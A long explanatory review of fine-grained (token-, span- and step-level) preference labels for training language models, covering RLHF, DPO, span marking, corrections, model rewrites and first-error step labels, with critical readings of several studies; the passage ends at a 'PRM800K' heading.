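# Token-Level and Step-Level Preference Labels from Human Annotators and LLM Judges

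## Whole-response comparisons and labels on parts of a response

A preference label records a judgement that one piece of text is better than another. Developers of large language models collect many of these labels and use them to train models to write text that people prefer. Usually the two pieces of text are complete answers to the same prompt, but labels can also apply to something smaller, such as a phrase, a sentence, one line of a worked solution, or the opening of an unfinished answer. These finer labels are called "token-level" and "step-level", after two of the units involved. The labeller may be a person or another language model acting as a judge.

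A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one of them to the text, and repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end. The finished text is the response, and the part of a response from its beginning up to some token is a prefix. Readers see sentences and steps of an argument in the response, but the procedure does not use these units.

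### From comparisons to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to train on comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, whose methods it then used for ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

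Most public preference datasets label whole responses. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including WebGPT, with 20,000 human comparisons, and HH-RLHF, with 170,000 chats in which a person marked the better of two replies. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the responses.

To turn a choice between two responses into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form, where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to one prompt:

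P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and about 1.31 if the labeller chose B, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses, because the formula uses only the gap.

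A popular shortcut skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF maximises, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. They show that at the optimum the reward of a response equals

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

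plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. In a comparison both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the remaining expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the language model itself on the pairs, as a classification problem. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more force where the model currently orders the two wrongly. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that training has shifted the odds between winner and loser by a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000. That sounds enormous, but it is spread over every token in two responses.

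### What one comparison leaves out

Take the question of why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon, and a model's four-sentence answer, A:

1. The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth.
2. Both take about 27 days.
3. It is the only moon in the solar system that does this.
4. The Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's early, faster spin until the two periods matched.

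The third sentence is false, since most large moons keep one face towards their planet. Answer B is a single sentence: "The Moon's spin and its orbit keep pace with each other, so roughly the same side faces us all the time." It is vaguer but true, so a careful labeller picks it.

A trainer learns from that label that A lost, but not why. The cause could equally have been the false claim, the length, the figure of 27 days or the tone. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary RLHF assigns the whole reward to the last token of the response and zero to every earlier token, apart from the drift penalty. DPO has no last-token reward, but the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update pushes against all four sentences of A, including the three true ones,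 and in favour of B's vagueness.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *SCAR* (2025), a paper on dividing one reward among many tokens, defines it for RLHF as working out which token choices helped or hurt the final outcome. The problem gets harder as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a mathematics competition, and an agent that browses or writes code may use several hundred thousand over dozens of turns. If such a run fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, a method that spreads a single verdict evenly also penalises dozens of sound actions.

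Whole-response rewards nevertheless work, and any case for finer labels has to account for that. They work partly for a statistical reason: true sentences about the Moon that are penalized in losing answers also appear in winning ones, so over enough comparisons the undeserved penalties tend to cancel. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, adds that the training algorithm carries the final reward back to every earlier time step, which makes a sparse signal dense in practice, and that human feedback is sparse but usually informative and accurate. This last claim seems weaker for long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared the same pairs of long, document-based responses, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level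 expected by chance.

Better arithmetic can also recover only so much about the parts of a response from whole-response comparisons. If a response's score is the sum of the rewards of its parts, a comparison constrains only the totals. A total of −1 for answer A fits a reward of −4 for the false sentence and 1 for each of the other three, but it also fits −0.25 for all four. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *S2T-RLHF* that splitting one noisy response-level score ever more finely can amplify the noise and destabilise training. They recommend the sentence as the main unit, arguing that raters judge claims, refusals and tone, which are mostly expressed in sentences, while a single token often has no meaning of its own. Their warning about noise concerns rewards that an algorithm derives from existing labels. It doesn't automatically apply when a rater is asked to judge sentence 3 directly,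 because that judgment adds new information. Their point about meaning still applies, because a rater can't sensibly judge a word like "the" on its own.

### The formats of finer labels

Finer labels differ in the unit they cover and the type of judgement they record. The unit can be a token, a span (any stretch of text that an annotator marks), a sentence, a step, or a prefix. A step is one part of a worked solution or of an agent's run, usually a line, a paragraph or an action. The judgement can be a verdict on one part by itself, such as "correct" or "contains an error", or a preference that ranks one item above another. The table applies the main formats to the Moon answer, treating each sentence as a step where a format uses steps.

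| Format | Unit | Type | The label for answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response comparison | Response | Preference | B is better than A |
| Span mark | Span | Verdict | "the only moon in the solar system": false |
| Sentence check | Sentence | Verdict | Sentence 3 contains an error; 1, 2 and 4 do not |
| Edit | Span, inside a full response | Correction, which yields a preference | Sentence 3 becomes "Most large moons do the same"; the edited answer is better than A |
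| Step verdicts | Step | Verdict | +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| First-error label | Step | Verdict | The earliest wrong step is step 3 |
| Next-step comparison | Step after a shared prefix | Preference | After sentences 1 and 2, "Most large moons do the same" is better than sentence 3 |
| Next-token comparison | Token after a shared prefix | Preference | After "It is", the token "one" (of many) is better than "the" (only) |
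| Prefix comparison | Two different prefixes | Preference | Sentences 1 and 2 of A are a better start than the first half of B |

Researchers often call both verdicts and preferences "step-level preferences", and many labels with this name are verdicts on a single step. The two kinds of label train a model differently. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the common version that Lambert describes, it learns from verdicts by predicting the probability that a step is correct, with a target of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The Bradley-Terry loss, which is used with preferences, depends only on the difference between the raw scores of two rival steps, so adding 5 to both scores leaves it unchanged. In a verdict model, adding 5 to the raw score of a step with even odds would raise its predicted probability of being correct to above 0.99.

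A preference can favor one bad step over another. If sentence 3 had been compared with "It is one of only two moons that do this", one of them would still have been preferred. Verdicts don't distinguish between two correct steps, even if one solves the problem and the other makes no progress. Lambert notes that the usual marks of −1, 0 and 1 for wrong, neutral and correct steps concern the correctness of the step, and not necessarily whether the solution is heading in the right direction. A preference can always be derived from different verdicts on two candidate steps, but verdicts can't be derived from a preference.

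Edits fall between whole-response comparisons and labels on parts of a response. In the procedure of CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators mark spans they dislike and tick reasons. The model that wrote the response then rewrites one disliked span at a time, and each version is treated as better than the one before, which gives a chain of preference pairs. No human compares these versions, so the preferences rest on the assumption that each rewrite helped. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that an intermediate version may be worse than its predecessor, for instance because its style is inconsistent.

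Comparisons between parts of a response differ in how much they hold fixed. When two candidate next steps follow the same prefix, the label compares only the steps. Two different prefixes may differ in every way, and the labeller has to weigh, for example, a precise opening against a vague one. In the table, A's opening wins although A as a whole lost. A common shortcut gives each prefix the label of the complete response it came from, which would mark A's opening as the loser. Comparing unfinished stretches of behaviour is older than RLHF for chatbots. Lambert traces the idea to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between segments of play.

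Some faults have no location in the response. If answer A had left out the role of gravity, an annotator would have had no words to mark. Wu and colleagues handled this by collecting labels for irrelevance on each sub-sentence, factual errors on each sentence, and missing information on the whole response.

### Choosing a format

The first step is to settle what a label means, which is easy to get wrong for small units. A −1 on sentence 3 means that the sentence is false. A lost prefix comparison may mean that the text so far is worse or that it seems likely to end badly, and a labeller without clear instructions could intend either. In *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a token "preference" comes from an automatic quality metric, without any person or language-model judge assessing the token. The method takes the two most likely next tokens at a point in a translation, has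 a model complete the translation three times from each, and prefers the token whose completions score higher on average.

Reliability also depends on the unit being labeled. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two workers rarely marked exactly the same span, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact spans and attribute it largely to omission, since nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault. That explanation is plausible, and it means that an unmarked sentence in such data may be fine or may contain a fault the annotator passed over. A trainer who treats unmarked sentences as free of faults will therefore reward some errors.

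Annotation time is only meaningful relative to the useful signal it produces. Annotators spend much of their time reading, and they read the same text whether they produce one label or ten. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds for a plain comparison of two responses and 455 seconds when annotators also marked and explained spans. The longer protocol could yield about ten training pairs for each one from the comparison, but the researchers caution against just counting pairs, because a pair that differs by one rewritten phrase may be less, or more, useful for training than a pair of independent answers.

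## Human marks on spans of text

People marked errors in machine-written text long before anyone trained a chatbot. Each year the Workshop on Machine Translation asks professional translators to mark the errors in the output of the leading systems. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) explains that each mark has a category and a severity. A translation's error score is the sum of 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error, 0.1 for each minor punctuation error, and 25 for each stretch that is not a translation at all. The workshop uses these scores to evaluate systems.

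Training on such marks also requires deciding how a mark should affect the model that wrote the text. The mark can become a penalty in reinforcement learning, a negative weight on the marked words, or an instruction to rewrite the passage. Annotators can instead type the correction themselves.

### From a mark to a reward

In 2023, Wu and colleagues designed the first full method for having people mark spans in chatbot-style answers. They took ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset and paired each with Wikipedia passages that contained the answer. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small model even then, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer about 2,850 further training questions. About 70 crowd workers took a qualification test, and the researchers hired 15 of them.

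A worker read the question, the passages and one answer, and first marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the remaining text, the worker marked every claim that the passages contradicted or did not support. The worker then marked the sentences in the passages that the answer should have used but didn't, and rewrote the answer to fix all of these problems. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent spans made up 76% of the marked errors, and factual errors made up the other 24%. Workers judged three-quarters of the answers incomplete.

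Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The relevance model predicts whether each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas, semicolons or full stops) contains an error. A sub-sentence counts as faulty if any marked span overlaps it, but the researchers discarded marks shorter than five words, which they attributed mostly to very strict workers. The factual model does the same for whole sentences and also takes the passages as input. Workers had not checked the facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left sentences with only an irrelevance mark out of the factual model's training rather than counting them as true. Both models learn from verdict labels and output +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error".

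Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on preferences they computed, not ones workers expressed. They matched the sub-sentences of each worker's rewritten answer to the passage sentences they most resembled, which gave a list of what a complete answer should draw on. They then sampled four new answers from the language model and scored each by the share of the list it covered. In each pair, they preferred the answer with the higher share. This gave 6,821 pairs for training with a Bradley-Terry loss.

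During training with PPO, the token at position t receives this reward:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T(k, j)] × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β × log( P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

The prompt is x, the response is y, the token is a_t, and s_t is all the text before it. The index k runs over the reward models, and j runs over the segments that model k scores. T(k, j) is the position of the last token of segment j, and the bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. R_k is the score from model k, and w_k is that model's weight. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. Each segment's score is therefore added only at its last token, so most tokens receive only the drift penalty.

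The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the first two models judge every part of the four-sentence Moon answer correctly. Sentences 1 and 2 each earn 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, or 0.8 in total. Sentence 3 is false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Sentence 4 contains a comma, so it counts as two sub-sentences for relevance and earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. These rewards favor dropping sentence 3 and keeping the others, while a single verdict on the whole answer could not distinguish between them.

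But the total favours Answer A, which scores 2.5 before completeness is counted. Answer B, the short, true sentence that a careful labeller preferred, has one comma and scores 1.1. Because the formula adds up rewards segment by segment, a long answer with a mistake can easily outscore a short one without. Even a true but irrelevant sentence adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so accurate padding raises the total.

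The relevance model limited padding. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 words, much of it copied from the passages. Removing the factual model shortened the average to 78 words and led to many invented claims. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened answers from 75 to 110 words, raised the share of sentences that passed the factual model from 76% to 86%, and cut the share of sub-sentences that passed the relevance model from 64% to 43%. As Wu and colleagues point out, adjusting the weights can customise a model for different users. But it also means that the developer decides how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false sentence, a trade-off that the labeller makes, however vaguely, when comparing whole responses.

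### Did the marks beat ranking?

For a baseline, the same workers ranked four sampled answers to each question, and Wu and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on the resulting pairs. They report that marking cost no more than ranking, with both tasks taking about six minutes and paying about $1.65 per question. The pay is weak evidence because the researchers set the same base rate for both tasks. The time is informative, but it compares marking and rewriting one answer with ranking four, and choosing between two answers would presumably be quicker than either.

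In the main comparison, human annotators judged overall quality on 200 test questions. They preferred the model trained on marks for 61 questions (30.5%), preferred the model trained on rankings for 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 ties. This difference is too small to show which method gives better overall quality. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 110 decided cases would occur about 29% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 points in favour of rankings to 16 points in favour of marks. Meeting the usual 5% significance threshold would have required a split of about 66 to 44. If the true difference is 6 points, a study would need around 1,200 questions to have a good chance of detecting it.

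The evidence is stronger for completeness. The model trained on marks won 19.5% of comparisons against the ranking model and lost 9.5% (39 to 19), and chance would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 80 tries. Wu and colleagues also claim that its answers were more complete than those of a T5 model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions, but that split was 44 to 34, which is well within chance. Human annotators also found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant passages in its answers than in the ranking model's. These advantages are real, but they are in the categories that the marks defined. Overall preference is a fairer comparison because it doesn't favour the marks by construction, and the lead there was small.

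The ranking baseline was also weak. Its reward model predicted the workers' choices correctly only 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. The completeness model reached 70.9%, and Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault. They may be right, but the two models were predicting different things. The ranking model predicted people's choices, which can be careless or idiosyncratic, while the completeness model predicted the output of a formula that counts matching passage sentences. A formula gives the same result every time, so its labels are easier to learn even if human judgements of completeness are as unreliable as human judgements of quality.

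The factual model had an accuracy of 77.8%. In its training data, 68% of the sentences had no error, so a model that never found an error would score about 68% on similar data. The relevance model's accuracy of 69.6% is a larger improvement over such a baseline, because its two classes were nearly equal in size and always choosing one would score only about 50%.

A side experiment on toxic language comes closer to isolating the value of location, and it needed no new marks. Wu and colleagues scored text from GPT-2 with Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier trained on human labels. In one run the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In another it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. The intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added up, so the total is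 the same apart from a constant, and the runs differ only in when the model is rewarded. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward. Fluency also improved, with perplexity (how surprising the text is to another language model, where lower is better) at 9.77 instead of 11.75.

This supports the idea that algorithms learn faster when the reward shows where a fault lies. The comparison is imperfect because the run with sentence rewards also had a weaker drift penalty (0.1 against 0.3), which by itself lowers toxicity. But a weaker penalty normally makes text less fluent, and here the text became more fluent. The outputs were also at most 48 tokens long, and a single final reward should be least harmful at that length.

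### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may mark different spans of it. In the third Moon sentence, "It is the only moon in the solar system that does this", one annotator could mark the word "only", another the phrase "the only moon in the solar system", and a third the entire sentence. All three would give the same reason, but they disagree completely if agreement means identical boundaries.

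Wu and colleagues measured the low agreement on boundaries on 300 answers that two workers each marked. The same workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. Wu and colleagues chose the units for the reward models on this basis, and the overlap rule means that the exact edge of a mark hardly matters in training. The percentages aren't corrected for agreement that would occur by chance. If two workers each called 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Workers could also see a human-written answer to each question while they marked, which most annotation projects can't offer. Wu and colleagues say that agreement on pairwise rankings was lower but give no figure.

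The December 2025 study by CH-Wang and colleagues had a harder task and no such key. Four annotators all marked the same 100 items, and their agreement was negligible on both the exact spans and the reasons they ticked. Omissions partly explain this, but annotators could also choose among 19 reasons for disliking a span, from "factually wrong" to "too wordy". They also highlighted long spans, with about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, or some 80 words per span. Annotators can place the boundaries of such long spans in many different ways.

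CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this variation reflects the breadth of human taste rather than noise. That seems reasonable for complaints about tone or length, since readers differ on what counts as padding, but it is less convincing for factual errors. If one annotator marks a false claim and three others don't, the three have probably just missed it. A dataset that mixes both kinds of complaint would benefit from treating them differently, for instance by accepting any confirmed factual mark and averaging over annotators only for matters of taste.

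A second pass can reduce omissions. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters of machine translations revise existing error marks, made either by people or by an automatic system. Checking a mark is easier than finding an error, but a tired rater might approve whatever is already marked. To test for this, the researchers planted false marks in one document per language pair. They picked random spans of one or two tokens that no human rater had marked and labelled them as major errors. They then mixed these with the marks of whichever rater had found the most errors, to make the false ones harder to spot. Any project that shows annotators earlier marks could add this check with little extra work.

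Exact boundaries also may not matter much for training. The best test is a machine translation study, *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), in which ten people, mostly students of translation or interpreting, worked on German translations of TED talks. In one mode they marked the wrong words. The researchers then fine-tuned the translation model on its own output, weighting the log-probability of each unmarked word by 0.5 and of each marked word by −0.5, which made unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. They evaluated the result with translation edit rate, roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn a translation into a reference translation.

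| Training signal | Edit rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.6 |
| Human marks on words | 57.4 |
| One weight per sentence, based on the share of words marked | 57.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |

Human marks beat random ones, which Kreutzer and colleagues rightly take as evidence that the marks carry a useful signal. But the random condition marked every word with a probability of one half, regardless of the sentence's quality, so it removed information about how bad each sentence was as well as where the errors were. The third row of the table keeps the amount of marking in each sentence and discards only the positions. Nearly all of the improvement remains, so in this experiment the number of wrong words mattered much more than which words were wrong.

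This should worry anyone who plans to pay for precise marks, but it may not apply to chatbots, because the comparison used single sentences, often short ones. Spreading a penalty over a dozen words does limited damage, whereas spreading it over a 500-word answer penalizes dozens of sentences that contain no error. The finding is consistent with Wu and colleagues' decision to locate errors only to the nearest sentence or clause.

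### Marking or correcting

A model can learn from a mark on the third Moon sentence what not to write, but not that most large moons behave the same way. It can learn both from a correction, but corrections take more work. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the same participants also corrected translations. Correcting a sentence took them about five times as long as marking one, and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The researchers conclude that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which exaggerates their data, but a fivefold difference in time is still large.

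The extra time spent on corrections brought very little benefit. Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 corrected sentences and about 1,000 marked sentences both reached an edit rate of 57.4 (lower is better). When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, which makes the annotation time about equal, the rate was 57.9. This comparison slightly disadvantages corrections, because the metric measures distance from an independent reference and a good correction may use different words. Ratings by three bilingual raters favored corrections somewhat more. They judged translations from the model trained on corrections better than the original model's in 49% of cases and worse in 35%, compared with 43% and 36% for the model trained on marks.

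People also behaved differently when marking errors than when correcting them. When correcting, they rewrote things that were fine. They left 26% of translations untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they would have marked. They also overlooked real errors. The model had translated the software name "cadnano" as "Caboano", and the corrected version still contained "Caboano". Kreutzer and colleagues call this a "telephone game" effect, in which editors notice obvious problems but miss a fluent mistake. Marking has a different limitation, since a person can't highlight a missing word or incorrect word order. Participants asked for a way to mark gaps. When they could choose the mode for each sentence, they chose marking 62% of the time, yet 60% of them said afterwards that they preferred correcting.

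Annotators agreed with each other more on corrections than on marks. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with the same reference points as kappa, was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated it from the share of words marked or changed in each sentence, so it measures whether two people thought a sentence was equally bad, not whether they found the same fault or drew the same boundaries around it. Even by this lenient measure, agreement on marks was low. When the same person annotated the same sentences twice, alpha was only 0.52 for marks, compared with 0.82 for corrections.

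Corrections are more attractive when the model could write endless alternatives and only one is true. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked on models that describe images and often mention things that aren't there. Their annotators took 1,400 responses and replaced each false segment with a true one. The average response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects, followed by positions and numbers. The original and the corrected response then form a preference pair. This preference is better supported than most derived ones, since a person looked at the image and changed the text because it was wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier asked people to mark inaccurate parts of image descriptions and trained the model to avoid them. Yu and colleagues criticise this approach because it never showed the model what it should have written.

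To make the corrections count for more, Yu and colleagues changed the way DPO scores a response. Plain DPO gives every token the same weight. Their version is

log π(y | x) = (1/N) × [ Σ over unchanged tokens of log p + γ × Σ over corrected tokens of log p ]

where p is the probability of a token given the prompt and the text before it, γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of the 64 tokens in a response belong to corrected segments, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to about 42%.

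The results are good, though the abstract makes them look simpler than they are. It reports a 34.8% cut in the hallucination rate. That is the relative drop for made-up objects, from 33.6% to 21.9% of responses in a human evaluation. For hallucinations of all kinds the rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative cut of about a quarter. There were 146 test samples, so the numbers translate into responses:

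| Model | Responses with any hallucination, of 146 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 109 |
| After tuning on an ordinary visual question-answering dataset | 95 |
| With corrections as well, plain DPO | 84 |
| With corrections as well, extra weight on corrected segments | 81 |

Half of the total improvement came from the ordinary dataset, whose answers people had written for another purpose. The corrections account for the other half, and for all of the improvement on objects. The extra weight on corrected segments, the only part of the method that explicitly uses the location of the errors, improved the result by three responses, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

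One reason to expect a small effect is that when two responses are identical up to the first correction, the tokens before it have the same probability in both and cancel in the DPO loss. A pair that differs in one phrase therefore already concentrates the training signal on that phrase and what follows, even if no one marks the error.

Yu and colleagues also claim that their method needs far less data than whole-response rankings. With 200 corrected responses, their model hallucinated about as rarely as it did with 2,200 rankings from a different project, LLaVA-RLHF. This is encouraging, but the rankings came from different annotators under different instructions. Testing the format alone would require the same people to rank and correct responses from the same model.

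### Marks as requests for a rewrite

Marking takes little effort and corrections are informative, so it makes sense to have people mark the text and a model correct it, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. They used GPT-4.1 to write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and sampled two answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Annotators marked both answers before choosing the better one. In 277 annotated responses, they marked 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones.

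For the span-by-span rewrites, Llama received the source document and all of the annotator's feedback, and worked from left to right. It could change words outside the span if the sentence needed it, so a badly placed boundary did little harm. A program measured how much the text changed at each step and sent back chains that made several edits at once. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 steps, and each step gives one pair of adjacent versions.

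The researchers trained several models on different selections of these pairs and had four people compare the answers on 40 new prompts, for a total of 263 comparisons. They report the results as Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The intervals below are for the difference between each model and the top one.

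| Model trained on | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final rewrites, by imitation only | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
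| Adjacent versions, sampled down | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | top |

The model trained on the full set of adjacent versions scores 169 points higher than the one trained on A/B choices, which means that people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The interval is very wide, from a 51% win rate, which is close to even, to 81%. Comparing the models at equal numbers of pairs is a better test of the format. The scores are then 1620 for rewritten pairs and 1465 for A/B choices, but CH-Wang and colleagues give no interval for that difference. A judge based on GPT-4 compared many more answers and put the A/B model further behind, at 1376 against 1602 for the same number of pairs. Together, these results are decent evidence that rewritten pairs are better training material than A/B choices, at least for a small model. CH-Wang and colleagues say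 they don't know whether the method would improve a frontier model.

The chain of small steps contributed much less. Using one pair per response, the original and the final rewrite, scored 1612, which CH-Wang and colleagues could not distinguish from 1634 given their intervals. They point out that a model could produce that pair in a single rewrite. They also suggest that one marked span per response might be enough, since 277 adjacent versions did as well as 1,303. That suggestion calls for caution, because the closest condition in their table, which fixes only the first disliked span, scored 1525.

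Adding marks took only 9% more annotation time than an A/B choice alone, but the annotators were already reading two long answers closely to compare them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long marking takes by itself. If annotators needed only a single answer, the procedure might take much less time, but it might also work less well if the comparison is what makes them read carefully. CH-Wang and colleagues raise this question and leave it open.

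A larger gap in the evidence is how much the human marks contributed. Llama rewrote its own answers given the document and instructions to improve them, and a model can often improve a draft without human help. Measuring the value of the marks would require comparing these rewrites with ones based on no marks or on randomly placed marks, as Kreutzer and colleagues did for translation. CH-Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they leave replacing human feedback with a model's to future work. Nor did anyone test the assumption that each of the 1,303 rewrites helped. Showing people a hundred pairs of adjacent versions in random order would indicate how often it holds, and would take an afternoon or two.

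CH-Wang and colleagues also found that training on adjacent versions with standard DPO sometimes made the model degenerate completely. The likely cause is a known weakness of DPO with near-identical pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and loser, and that gap can grow while both become less probable. For example, if the winner's log-probability falls from −200 to −230 and the loser's from −201 to −240, the gap widens from 1 to 10 and the loss goes down. But the model is now far less likely to write the better answer, and the lost probability has gone to other text that nobody has looked at. The researchers tried several losses designed for similar pairs and used separate validation prompts to choose the best one for each kind of data. APO-down, a variant of DPO, worked best for every kind of rewritten pair, and plain DPO worked best for ordinary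 A/B choices.

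## Human labels on steps of reasoning

A maths solution is easier to label in parts than a chatbot's answer. It usually has one step per line, so annotators don't have to decide where a fault begins and ends, and most steps are clearly right or wrong. When people label steps, they nearly always judge whether each step is correct.

### The first-error convention

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared training on steps with training on final answers, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step has a major mistake if it contains an incorrect statement or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The steps before the marked one count as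 correct, while the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect.

Suppose a shop buys 6 boxes of 12 mugs at $3 a mug, 5 mugs break, and the shop sells the rest at $5 each. What is its profit?

| Step | Judged by itself | Label under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 12 = 72 mugs | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 72 − 5 = 65 mugs to sell | Wrong (it should be 67) | Incorrect |
| 3. 65 × $5 = $325 in sales | Sound arithmetic on a wrong number | Incorrect |
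| 4. 72 × $3 = $216 in costs | Correct | Incorrect |
| 5. $325 − $216 = $119 profit | A new slip, which cancels the earlier one | Incorrect |

The profit is $119, so a program that checks only the answer would accept this solution. Under the convention, the annotator's single mark at step 2 exposes the error and produces all five labels. The labels show that the solution first goes wrong at step 2, but not that step 4 is correct and doesn't depend on step 2, or that step 5 contains a mistake of its own. They are still accurate in the sense Uesato and colleagues intended, since their process reward model predicts whether the steps *so far* are correct, but they would mislead a trainer who read "incorrect" as a judgment of step 4 alone.

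Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualification test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later dropped four annotators who often disagreed with the others, which left 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, far above the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found for comparisons of long answers. The agreement is slightly inflated because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to decide which annotators to drop.

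Agreement was much lower when annotators looked for hidden mistakes in solutions with the right answer. They agreed on whether a solution was clean 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were clean, so annotators who flagged them at random at the same rate would have agreed about 80% of the time. Some cases are hard to judge. One solution has correct arithmetic but includes the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". In another, which Uesato and colleagues say they would have accepted, an annotator marked a blank line as the first mistake. People seem to locate a mistake reliably when they know from a wrong answer that there must be one, but less reliably when the answer is right.

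The labels made little difference. Uesato and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write 96 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to choose among them. With an outcome reward model, which learns only whether final answers are right, 14.8% of the chosen answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with the process reward model. For each reward model, annotators also checked 200 chosen solutions with right answers. They found mistakes in 4.4% (about nine) for the outcome model and 3.5% (about seven) for the process model. But the process model started from the outcome model's parameters and then learned from only 1,560 more solutions, so the two were unlikely to differ much.

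The outcome model had also partly learned to check steps, even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its answer-based training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad steps can more easily lead to a result that people rate highly.

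### PRM800K

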